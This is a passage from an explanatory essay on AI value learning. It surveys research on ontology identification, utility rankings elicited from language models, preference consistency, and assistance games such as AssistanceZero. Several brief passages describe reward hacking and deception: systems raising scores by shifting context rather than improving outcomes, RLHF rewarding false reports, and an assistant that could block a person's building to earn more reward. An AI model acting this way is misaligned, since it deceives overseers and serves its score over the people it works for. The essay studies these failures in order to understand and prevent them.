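| New location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old location | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old location 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

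The robot still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The old and new models match well there because the robot can see when it has reached the end, but they match poorly in the middle of the corridor. A step right from new location 3 always leads to location 4, yet a prediction made through the old model gives location 4 a probability of only 36% and location 5 a probability of 50%.

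De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It takes too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the robot's sensors and actions stay the same. It also matches states only by how they behave and what the robot sees. If the corridor looked and behaved the same in both directions, the method could map the old right end to either the new right end or the new left end, with no basis for choosing between them.

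### Valuing things that may not exist

De Blanc's programmers wrote the old model themselves, but a system that learns people's preferences also has to infer the world model in which those preferences are defined. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that this is the main conceptual barrier to AI alignment.

Wentworth starts from the fact that people mostly care about things they infer, which statisticians call latent variables, rather than what they observe directly. Someone can want a stranger to be happy without ever meeting him, and a system that only made him look happy would not give her what she wants. But "happy" is a concept in her model of the world, and a system with a different model has to identify what, if anything, that concept refers to.

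Some concepts clearly refer to something. Trees form a repeating pattern, and examining one helps to predict what others are like, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise them. Other concepts, such as ghosts, probably refer to nothing. A system learning a person's preferences may make wrong predictions if it adopts her model of the world, but her utility function may be undefined if the system uses its own.

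Suppose a resident wants the town to leave a field alone because she believes her ancestors' spirits live there and building on it would anger them. An AI system whose model of the world has no spirits could drop them from her utility function, which would then give it no reason to oppose building. De Blanc's method would probably protect the field. In her model, the spirits are content when the field is untouched, so the new model's untouched field most closely matches the state she values. Both results are consistent with everything she has said and done. If she stopped believing in spirits, she might lose interest in the field, or she might still want to leave it alone to honour her ancestors.

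Asking a person to judge the system's plans directly doesn't always help. Wentworth points out that a premodern person's model of the world might have had no place for genetic engineering, so she could not have judged a plan that relied on it.

### Who owns the sky?

In the spirits example, the old concept fails to refer to anything. Sotala describes a legal case in which the old concept still applied, but people changed it anyway. American law traditionally gave a landowner control of everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". When aeroplanes arrived, an airline crossing the country would have needed permission from every landowner along the route. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946.

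The old rule needed no translation, since an aeroplane over a farm is above the farmer's land. A system that had learned the rule and applied it would have stopped airlines from operating. Sotala suggests that people accepted the change because landowners lost little and a new kind of travel became possible. A learner that recorded the preference for unlimited ownership but not the reasons for it could not have made that judgement.

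Before aeroplanes, landowners had few occasions to show whether they cared about the sky only for quiet, sunlight and room to build, or also as a matter of principle. If they cared only for those practical reasons, their preference never changed, and "indefinitely upwards" was just a convenient way to put it. A learner that knew those reasons could have predicted the new rule. But some landowners might have liked to charge airlines a toll. Congress weighed landowners' interests against those of travellers, and a system that made the same revision unasked would be making a political decision on everyone's behalf.

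### One problem or two?

Some researchers suspect that ontology identification is part of the larger problem of separating what people want from their mistakes. Suppose a farmer pays a dowser to find water with a forked stick. A learner that assumes the farmer shares its model of the world, in which sticks can't detect water, will infer that she enjoys the ceremony or chose badly by chance. A learner with a good account of human error would infer that she wants water and falsely believes the stick can find it. To infer this, it must first relate her model of the world to its own. A full solution to goal inference would therefore include a way to translate between models, but translation alone would not show which of her choices were mistakes.

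This is a good reason not to count the two problems as separate obstacles to learning from people. But ontology identification is also worth studying alone, because a system for making diamond has no human errors to interpret and still has to identify carbon in its description of the world. The case of the resident's field is harder than that of the farmer's water because correcting the resident's belief doesn't reveal what she would want next. A learner could try to predict this, but the answer may depend on how she lost her belief, and the same difficulty arose with preferences on reflection.

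### Do capable learners settle on the same concepts?

Translating preferences between descriptions would be much easier if capable learners tended to describe the world in similar terms. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite several reasons to expect that they do. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have divided the world into roughly the right things. Researchers also find human-recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes successfully join parts of different networks.

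Wentworth and Lorell prove when a translation is guaranteed. Alice and Bob observe two distant regions of a gas and make the same predictions about them. Each explains what the regions have in common by some hidden quantity. Once that quantity is known, observing one region gives no further information about the other. Alice can be sure that her quantity can be calculated from Bob's, whichever one he uses, exactly when each region alone is enough to determine hers.

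Temperature meets this condition when the gas has settled, because a thermometer gives the same reading in either region. Bob's quantity must account for everything the regions share, including temperature, so it must contain temperature. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use a full description of either region as his hidden quantity, so Alice's quantity must be calculable from each.

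The theorem holds approximately when its conditions are approximately true, and Alice and Bob can disagree about other observations. A chemist and a nuclear physicist could therefore share a concept of temperature while disagreeing about radioactivity. But Wentworth and Lorell note that such quantities don't always exist. Fairness and dignity are much less clear cases than temperature.

Researchers can look for convergence between two neural networks by giving them the same inputs and comparing the lists of numbers, called representations, that they produce. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

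Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. With some common measures, longer lists of numbers look more alike even when they are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives two networks with 30 and 40 layers 1,200 chances of a high score.

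To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs so that, for example, one network's representation of a picture was paired with the other's representation of an unrelated caption. They counted only similarity above the level that shuffled pairs produced. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks' representations were still similar in which inputs were close neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were.

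Even this result is disputed. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that agreement about neighbours collapsed on larger sets of inputs and concluded that the shared structure is coarse. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the collapse at least partly to scale, since a fixed number of neighbours covers a smaller area when there are more inputs.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models 0.612. Training made the models less alike, so much of their similarity must come from their common design. Gröger and colleagues found that longer lists inflate this measure, but training doesn't change the length of a model's lists, so this is unlikely to explain the difference.

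The networks' agreement about neighbours could help a system find diamond under a new description of physics, because the system could look for whatever is closest to the old examples. But a utility function also requires the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, and the networks disagreed about distances.

### Concepts that change during a conversation

Language models already use words like "honest" and "harmful" much as people do, so designers might be able to take human concepts from a language model instead of building them. Researchers have found directions in the models' representations that correspond to such concepts. For example, the representations of true answers may lie further along one direction than those of false answers. *Representations in Motion* (2026) notes that these directions do not always work for new phrasings.

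Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether these representations remain stable as a conversation develops. They used yes-or-no questions to find directions for factual and ethical answers in Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. Both directions flipped, so unethical answers now lay on the "ethical" side.

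Perhaps the directions had only tracked which answer the model was expected to give. The researchers therefore found a new direction for factual answers that worked on opposite day as well. They replayed two conversations to the model, one in which an AI discusses its own consciousness and one in which it makes claims about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Basic science facts mostly stayed on the correct side, but answers related to the conversation flipped. The share of questions that the model answered correctly changed in a similar way:

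| Questions | No earlier conversation | After talk of consciousness | After talk of chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakra questions are a clearer test than the questions about consciousness, for which the researchers had to treat denying consciousness as the correct answer. The effect was much weaker after the model wrote a science-fiction story, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role, because its representations switched back and forth when it took both sides of an argument. They tested only a few conversations and could not confirm that the directions caused the answers.

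This experiment changed the context without optimising anything, but it shows why optimisation could be dangerous. A system that took its utilities from the "ethical" direction could raise its score by changing the context in which the model evaluates an outcome, without improving the outcome. When chatbots have been trained against reward models, scores have already risen while the quality of the answers fell.

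### Recognising a value and acting on it

These experiments all test whether a system can recognise a concept, and good results may mislead even about that. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that exams designed for people are valid tests of a language model only if it misunderstands concepts in the ways that people do. A student who can answer a dozen questions about consent probably understands it, because people who don't would get some of them wrong. A model might answer them all correctly and then misjudge another case that no person would find difficult.

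A system might recognise every case correctly and still not care. Soares compares this with people who understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but don't share that purpose, and so feel no need to give up contraception. Likewise, a system with a direction that separates ethical from unethical answers might use the distinction to help people, to deceive them, or not at all.

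Designers could try to connect the system's concept of honesty to its goals, for example by rewarding outcomes that the system classifies as honest. They would then need to know how much honesty matters compared with other values. Two people can agree about which statements in a town's history are lies but disagree about whether the council should have lied to prevent a panic.

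## Can language models supply a ranking of world-states?

A health questionnaire can rank only the states that its dimensions describe, but a language model can compare any two situations that someone can put into words, without anyone listing the attributes in advance. The model has also learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people want and why. A designer could therefore ask it which of two worlds is better, or which one a particular person would choose.

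### Ranking 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" Each model had to reply "A" or "B". A model's "preference" here means a pattern in such replies, whatever produces it.

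Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs. The researchers' program used only some of these pairs, focusing on outcomes that seemed close in utility and that it had rarely compared. It posed most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

The researchers then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average utility μ and its own spread σ:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

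If x has an average of 1, the other outcome has an average of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model chooses x 76% of the time. Raising the spread of x to 3 lowers this to 62%, so a large spread represents an outcome about which the answers vary.

The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. The largest models' choices formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) in less than 1% of triples, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. In larger models, the researchers could also predict an outcome's utility quite well from the model's internal activity as it processed the outcome.

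Another test checked whether a model's utility for a gamble matched the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 2 and $0 has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 1. The mismatch was smaller in more capable models, including when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average of its utilities for individual candidates winning, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning.

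The more capable models also tended to value some states as means to others. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the causal links unrealistic, for instance by stipulating that hard work made promotion less likely. De Font-Reaulx argued that people's values have the same structure, and that this structure lets others predict preferences that nobody has observed.

### What one sentence leaves open

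These results come close to what decision theory requires of a utility function, and they cover a far more varied set of options than films or radio licences. But each of the 500 outcomes is a proposition. By Jeffrey's formula, its value is an average over all the worlds in which it is true, weighted by how probable each world is. The sentence doesn't specify those probabilities, so the model has to supply them.

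In the election test, models do this averaging fairly consistently when a party's victory is broken down into victories by its individual candidates. But a candidate's victory is still a proposition, so its utility is also an average over possible worlds. The experiment produces 500 such averages, and nobody knows which worlds went into them.

A sentence can be true in very different world-states, which matters when a system acts on a ranking of sentences. If a language model ranks "poverty falls by 10%" highly, the ranking presumably reflects a fall caused by economic growth or better welfare payments, though the sentence would also be true if an epidemic killed a tenth of the world's poor. Someone who reads the ranking can ignore that possibility, but a system that searches for the easiest way to make highly ranked sentences true might not.

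Longer descriptions would help, though they can't specify a whole world. Recording one yes-or-no fact about each of 8 billion people takes 8 billion bits. A prompt of a million tokens (word fragments) carries at most about 18 million bits if there are 200,000 possible tokens. People don't need most of those facts to judge a world, so a good summary might be enough. But someone would have to decide what to include, which is the difficulty health economists have with their list of dimensions. An advantage of a language model over a questionnaire is that a designer can ask it what the summary left out.

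### Whose ranking is it?

Mazeika and colleagues also used their method to calculate exchange rates between lives. For each country, they fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 lower for the first, saving ten people in the first is worth about the same as saving one person in the second. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Few people would endorse this, and the researchers note that asking the model outright may produce a denial of any such preference.

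A consistent ranking can also clearly favour one side of a question on which informed people disagree. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to compare all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each. Its choices were transitive in 99.78% of sampled triples. The model favoured emotionally responsive teaching, but 17 experts disagreed about how an AI tutor should handle a stressed pupil. One wanted the tutor simply to provide emotional support, eight wanted it to refer the pupil to a human, and eight thought both approaches had a place.

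One response is to train the model towards people's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tried this by simulating a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to discuss public questions. They drew profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation and income, and had a 70-billion-parameter language model answer as each citizen would. Six simulated citizens voted on each of 12,746 questions. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match the proportions of votes.

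On questions not used in training, the smaller model's agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its positions on US policies also became less partisan. Designers can therefore change a model's choices by training it on target answers, and at least some of the change carries over to other questions.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether the target was right. The 90.6% measures agreement with another model's impression of Americans, and no actual citizens voted. The researchers assigned each profile to the Democrats or Republicans at random, so party had no connection with age, state or income. Six votes are also a small sample: if 60% of a population favours one option, a random group of six will favour the other 18% of the time and tie 28% of the time. Finally, the held-back questions were new pairings of the same 373 outcomes, each of which appeared in about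 55 training questions on average, so a high score didn't require the model to judge unfamiliar outcomes.

### When the model has no preference

A forced choice between "A" and "B" has no option for indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, offered $3,000 or a car, chose whichever was labelled "A". It always chose the money when offered $10,000, and always chose the car when offered $1,000. They concluded that always picking "A" indicates indifference, and that researchers should average over both orders to turn it into a 50–50 answer. Averaging made the fitted utilities more accurate in many models.

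However, indifference is only one explanation. If GPT-4o still picked "A" at $3,100, the small-improvement test would instead suggest a gap in its ranking or uncertainty about what the car is worth.

Forced choices can also make a trivial preference look strong, because a model that always breaks ties the same way produces the same data as one with a strong preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of lives in different countries but allowed the model to say it was indifferent. GPT-4o then valued the lives equally. However, its makers may have trained it to give the neutral answer, which could hide a real tendency.

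Researchers can also include "it depends" among the answers a model can choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a method that offers four answers: the first option, the second option, "equal preference", and "depends / cannot decide". The method combines results from five wordings of the question so that the share of neutral answers reflects the model's uncertainty more than the phrasing of any one prompt. A learner that left out the neutral answers could fit a complete ranking to a model that has only a partial one.

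### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version depended on how they presented the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated across these changes.

Other researchers have found larger effects. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. According to *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), changing the language of 18 dilemmas moved eight models' choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average and reversed two to six choices per model. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other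 Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that the prompt can activate or suppress particular preferences, including a preference for the first option.

These findings are compatible. A model will rank an asteroid strike below a kayak in any language, and a few hundred comparisons like that produce a high correlation even if many close choices change. A system choosing the best of many good worlds would depend on those close choices.

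Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, examined whether the inconsistencies are just noise. Seven models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, such as judging jokes or deciding whom a runaway car should hit. If one set of utilities with the same kind of random error for every item explains the choices, then when A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this condition more than noise could explain, even with the wording and order fixed.

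This doesn't entirely rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model can also break the condition when outcomes have different spreads. But whatever the spreads, it can't produce a cycle in which each option beats the next more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

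They suggest that a model may draw on several consistent rankings. Suppose a model ranks three worlds A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, each a third of the time. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. A learner that fitted a single utility function would give all three worlds the same utility, although every ranking puts one world first. On the moral dilemmas, the best fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of almost five rankings, though the method is less reliable with that many. The best fit for Gemma 4 31B used only one, and the best fit for the human data used between two and three, perhaps because different people gave the answers.

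### Improving an outcome

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this on 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. They had a language model write three better and three worse versions of each outcome, revised some by hand, and used another model to check the order. They then compared each of the seven versions, including the original, with the same 30 statements, 20 times per statement. The model being tested should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse version over that statement.

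| Model | Chose the better version when comparing two directly | Win rate never fell as the outcome improved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 98.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% |
| Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% |

Across 16 model configurations, the average in the last column was 59.5%. The models clearly recognised which version was better, but often failed to apply that judgement when the alternative was something else. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini, which counts against the idea that consistency simply grows with scale. Reasoning before answering usually helped, though one model, GLM-4.5, did worse with it.

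The overall trend was upward, and the test is strict, since one small dip in seven win rates counts as a failure. It is also harder to pass than a search for cycles among random outcomes, most of which are far apart. But an optimiser improves an outcome step by step, so if the utilities sometimes fall as the world gets better, it may stop early or turn in the wrong direction. Failures were most common for outcomes about religion and personal freedom, where people's views conflict, and least common for outcomes about protecting life and species.

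Further training can also weaken a ranking. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on invented documents to give it one narrow habit, such as promoting itself. The average strength of its preferences over 500 items fell from 65.3 to 33.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, which means the fitted probability of choosing the favoured item in a pair fell from 83% to 67% on average. Strength fell less, to 44.5, when they trained an earlier version of the model and transferred the change to the finished one. Designers would therefore need to recheck a model's ranking after updating it.

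### Do the fitted utilities affect what models do?

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. However, these are still questions about preferences. A better test would use a task in which the preferred outcome is only an incentive.

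Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do better work when it could bring about an outcome they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models in four domains, which covered policies and saving the lives of animals or of people from different countries and religions. The utilities predicted new choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. They were told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the task and low in the other. A panel of three language models compared the pieces from the two versions without seeing the promises.

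| Difference between the two prompts | How often the panel chose the expected side | Clear effects among 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 0 |
| A direct appeal for effort | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The other rows show that the models could do better work and that the panel could recognise it. The promised outcome could also affect quality, since work done for an obviously harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. But larger gaps in utility made no difference to quality, nor did allowing the models to reason in the essay task, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the work.

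Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and preferences may affect other kinds of behaviour. They cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

A language model's ranking could still be useful even if it doesn't motivate the model itself, because designers could extract the utilities and give them to a separate planning program. But they couldn't assume that a model acting for people would pursue the outcomes it ranks highly when asked. They also couldn't check the ranking against the model's everyday behaviour, as economists can when they compare what people say in surveys with what they buy.

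### Interviewing people

If a language model's own ranking is the wrong one, the model could instead learn a particular person's. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas used language models to interview people. The models generated open questions or borderline cases, then used the replies to predict further judgements. The topics were which articles a person would like, what counts as a valid email address, and a moral question. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people wrote or examples they labelled, and people found that they took less effort.

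The participants also said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This is an advantage over a fixed questionnaire, which won't cover sleep if its designers forgot to include it. An interviewer could ask the town's resident why she wants to keep the clinic, and learn whether she would accept a distant hospital with excellent ambulances.

More recent systems turn a person's description of her preferences into data for a decision procedure. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes several, including LILO, which uses a language model to produce explicit utilities, and PEBOL, which updates its estimates of how much a person values each item. A designer can also ask a model what change in price would make the person indifferent between two offers. This gives the strength of a preference in a single answer, while a learner working from choices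 would need to vary the price and fit a choice model.

Such answers have to agree with one another to be useful. If a model estimates that a person would pay $50 more for flight A than for flight B, and $30 more for B than for C, it should estimate $80 more for A than for C. The paper finds that models' judgements are not self-consistent in this sort of setting. The model can introduce the inconsistency when it converts the person's words into numbers, even if her preferences are consistent.

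An interview also covers very little of what a world-state contains. Two residents could give the same answers about clinics, schools and taxes but disagree about surveillance, which the interviewer never mentioned. The model would guess their views on surveillance from its general picture of similar people. For most features of a world, a ranking based on an hour's conversation would therefore reflect the model's assumptions, adjusted by a few facts about the person.

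### Predicting choices in experiments

Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced a more general predictor, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. For people left out of the training data, Centaur gave the option they chose a geometric average probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for models that psychologists had built for the individual experiments. Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure.

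Critics question what Centaur has learned. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in some experiments, for example by telling Centaur always to choose the same option. It still tended to predict the choices people had made under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied partly on statistical patterns in the records instead of understanding the task. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices without using a real person's choices to correct it along the way, and its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

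That weakness would be serious for world-states, because nobody has a record of choices between civilisations that could serve as evidence the way someone's last 50 choices between two slot machines are excellent evidence about the 51st. The experiments mostly involve gambles, games, memory and learning, with small stakes and results within minutes. Even if they show that Centaur can predict how the resident will bet $5, they don't show whether it can predict her choice between two constitutions.

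Even perfect predictions of a person's answers would include her mistakes. If she chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected, an accurate predictor will reproduce both answers, and a designer still has to decide which of them reflects what she wants.

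## Can an AI system act well without a ranking of whole states?

To repair a boiler, a plumber needs to know that the customer wants hot water, a fair bill and no leaks, but not which of two constitutions the customer would rather live under. Several researchers have proposed that AI systems could work similarly, by learning what matters for a particular job, following agreed rules, or asking when they are unsure. If these methods are enough, designers may never need a learned ranking of world-states.

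### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by Paul Christiano, describes two ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, a system learns a person's preferences over very long-run outcomes. It could keep pursuing her goals after she died, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. At the narrow end, a system learns the smaller goals she is pursuing now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a software bug without introducing new ones. It corrects what she would recognise as mistakes, but doesn't replace her plans with very different ones.

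The ambitious version requires answers to the questions people find hardest, such as which creatures matter and how to weigh one's own welfare against other people's. The narrow version has a lower standard. Where a person's preferences are unclear or inconsistent, Christiano is satisfied if the system does at least as well as a human would and makes the kinds of improvement people reliably accept.

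Researchers also call a method narrow if it produces the right behaviour in a limited domain without representing preferences. The simplest such method is imitation, which limits a system to the skill of the person it copies. A system trained on people's comparisons of behaviour can exceed that skill, because people can often recognise a better performance than they could give themselves.

Inferring a goal can also be safer than imitation. Suppose a cook makes soup half the time and a soufflé the other half, but her robot can only make soup. If the robot imitates her, it will try to make a soufflé on half the evenings and fail, but if it infers that she wants something edible, it can make soup every evening.

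Christiano raises the main objection himself. People will eventually want AI systems to make much better long-term plans than humans can, and a system that helps only with this week's goals seems unable to do that. He replies that many useful goals are instrumental, such as gaining resources, understanding the world better and staying in control of one's AI systems. A system could use all its abilities to pursue these goals and leave people to decide how to use the resources. It could also help people deliberate by catching errors in their reasoning, which doesn't require knowing their deepest values. And people with good assistants for short-term goals might be able to carry out very sophisticated plans of their own.

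This defence depends on the system learning a robust concept of "meaningful control". Christiano argues that the system wouldn't have to settle cases where people's intuitions conflict, because it could keep asking them as circumstances changed. That seems right for clear cases, such as a system that locks its users out. But suppose a system writes a mayor's briefing, drafts her options and predicts how she will react to each one. People would disagree about whether she is in control when she approves one, and such cases would become more common as systems did more of the work.

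### Asking instead of guessing

In an assistance game, a person and an AI system act in the same environment and share the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Researchers write the unknown goal as θ. The system starts with a probability for each possible θ, updates these probabilities as it watches the person, and tries to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · R(state, person's action, system's action; θ) ]

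where E means the average over everything the system is uncertain about, the sum runs over the time steps t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a system has to order materials for the town's bridge and assigns a 60% probability to the council wanting stone and 40% to steel. The right bridge is worth 10, the wrong one is worth −10, and asking the council subtracts 1. Ordering stone immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and asking first has a value of 10 − 1 = 9, so the system asks. It would order without asking if its confidence in either material were above 95%.

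An assistance game also removes one reason for a system to deceive people. In the earlier example of a friend who needs to go into hiding, RLHF rewards the system for a false report if the report earns a good rating. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the friend is actually safe, so a false report doesn't increase it by itself.

The system still has to infer θ from what people say and do, which requires a model of how people choose. If that model is wrong, the system can become more than 95% confident in the wrong θ, and it will then stop asking questions. And if the list of possible goals omits something people care about, the system won't consider it, however long it observes them.

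### Building houses in Minecraft

Researchers could previously solve assistance games only in toy worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised the number to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In its game, a person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft. Each of the world's 11 × 10 × 10 = 1,100 positions holds one of ten types of block, including air. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house, but the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. The pair gains a point each time either of them correctly places or breaks a block, and loses a point for each mistake. The researchers tested assistants on houses kept out of the training data.

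The first attempt used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. An assistant trained with PPO easily built houses when it had the blueprint, but without the blueprint it learned to do almost nothing. Most of its early attempts were wrong and lowered its score. The score also changed with the person's actions, which made the effect of the assistant's own actions hard to detect.

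Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could earn more reward by preventing the person from building and placing the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate the result of any move, but an assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks will earn points. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to produce four outputs from the history of the game:

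- probabilities for the type of block that belongs in each position
- probabilities for the person's next action
- an estimate of the points still to come
- suggestions for the assistant's next action.

The program chooses an action by simulating many possible continuations. In each one, it tries an action for the assistant, draws an action for the person from the network's predictions, and estimates the points by averaging over the possible goals. It then favours the actions it tried most often in the simulations.

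During training, the program has access to the true goal of each practice game, so it can correct the network's predictions afterwards. The network's predictions tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier ones.

The practice games also require a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulations and compared them with recordings of five real people. Two of the simulations were trained only to earn points, and one of these approximated the Boltzmann-rational model. After five minutes, these two had finished 96% and 97% of a house, while real people had finished 42%. They were by far the worst at predicting what people did. Simulations that only imitated the recordings predicted people's actions well but finished at most 18% in that time. The researchers chose a simulation that combined imitation with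 planning and finished 44%.

A version of the choice model usually used to infer preferences from behaviour described people's behaviour poorly even when they were copying a blueprint, which is a reason for caution about such inference methods.

The table shows how the assistants performed with two of the simulated people.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House finished | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
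|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Predicts the person's next action and takes it | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and planning | The same, then trained to copy an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
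| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistant that takes the person's predicted next action resembles a code-completion tool. The one that also copies an expert resembles a chatbot after the first stage of its usual training, before RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF because people would have had to judge single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up.

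Real people also tested the assistants. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions, in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too tall and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

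### Why 10⁴⁰⁰ goals were manageable

Identifying one of 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely goals would take at least 1,329 yes-or-no answers. AssistanceZero predicts ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, 11,000 in total, so it never has to treat the goals as separate options. Points add up block by block, so these probabilities are enough to estimate the immediate value of any action. If the network gives an 80% probability that an empty position should contain stone, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average.

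The health questionnaire used 20 penalties and the same additive structure to value 3,125 states. If the value of a window depended on whether the whole front of the house was symmetrical, separate probabilities for each position would no longer be enough.

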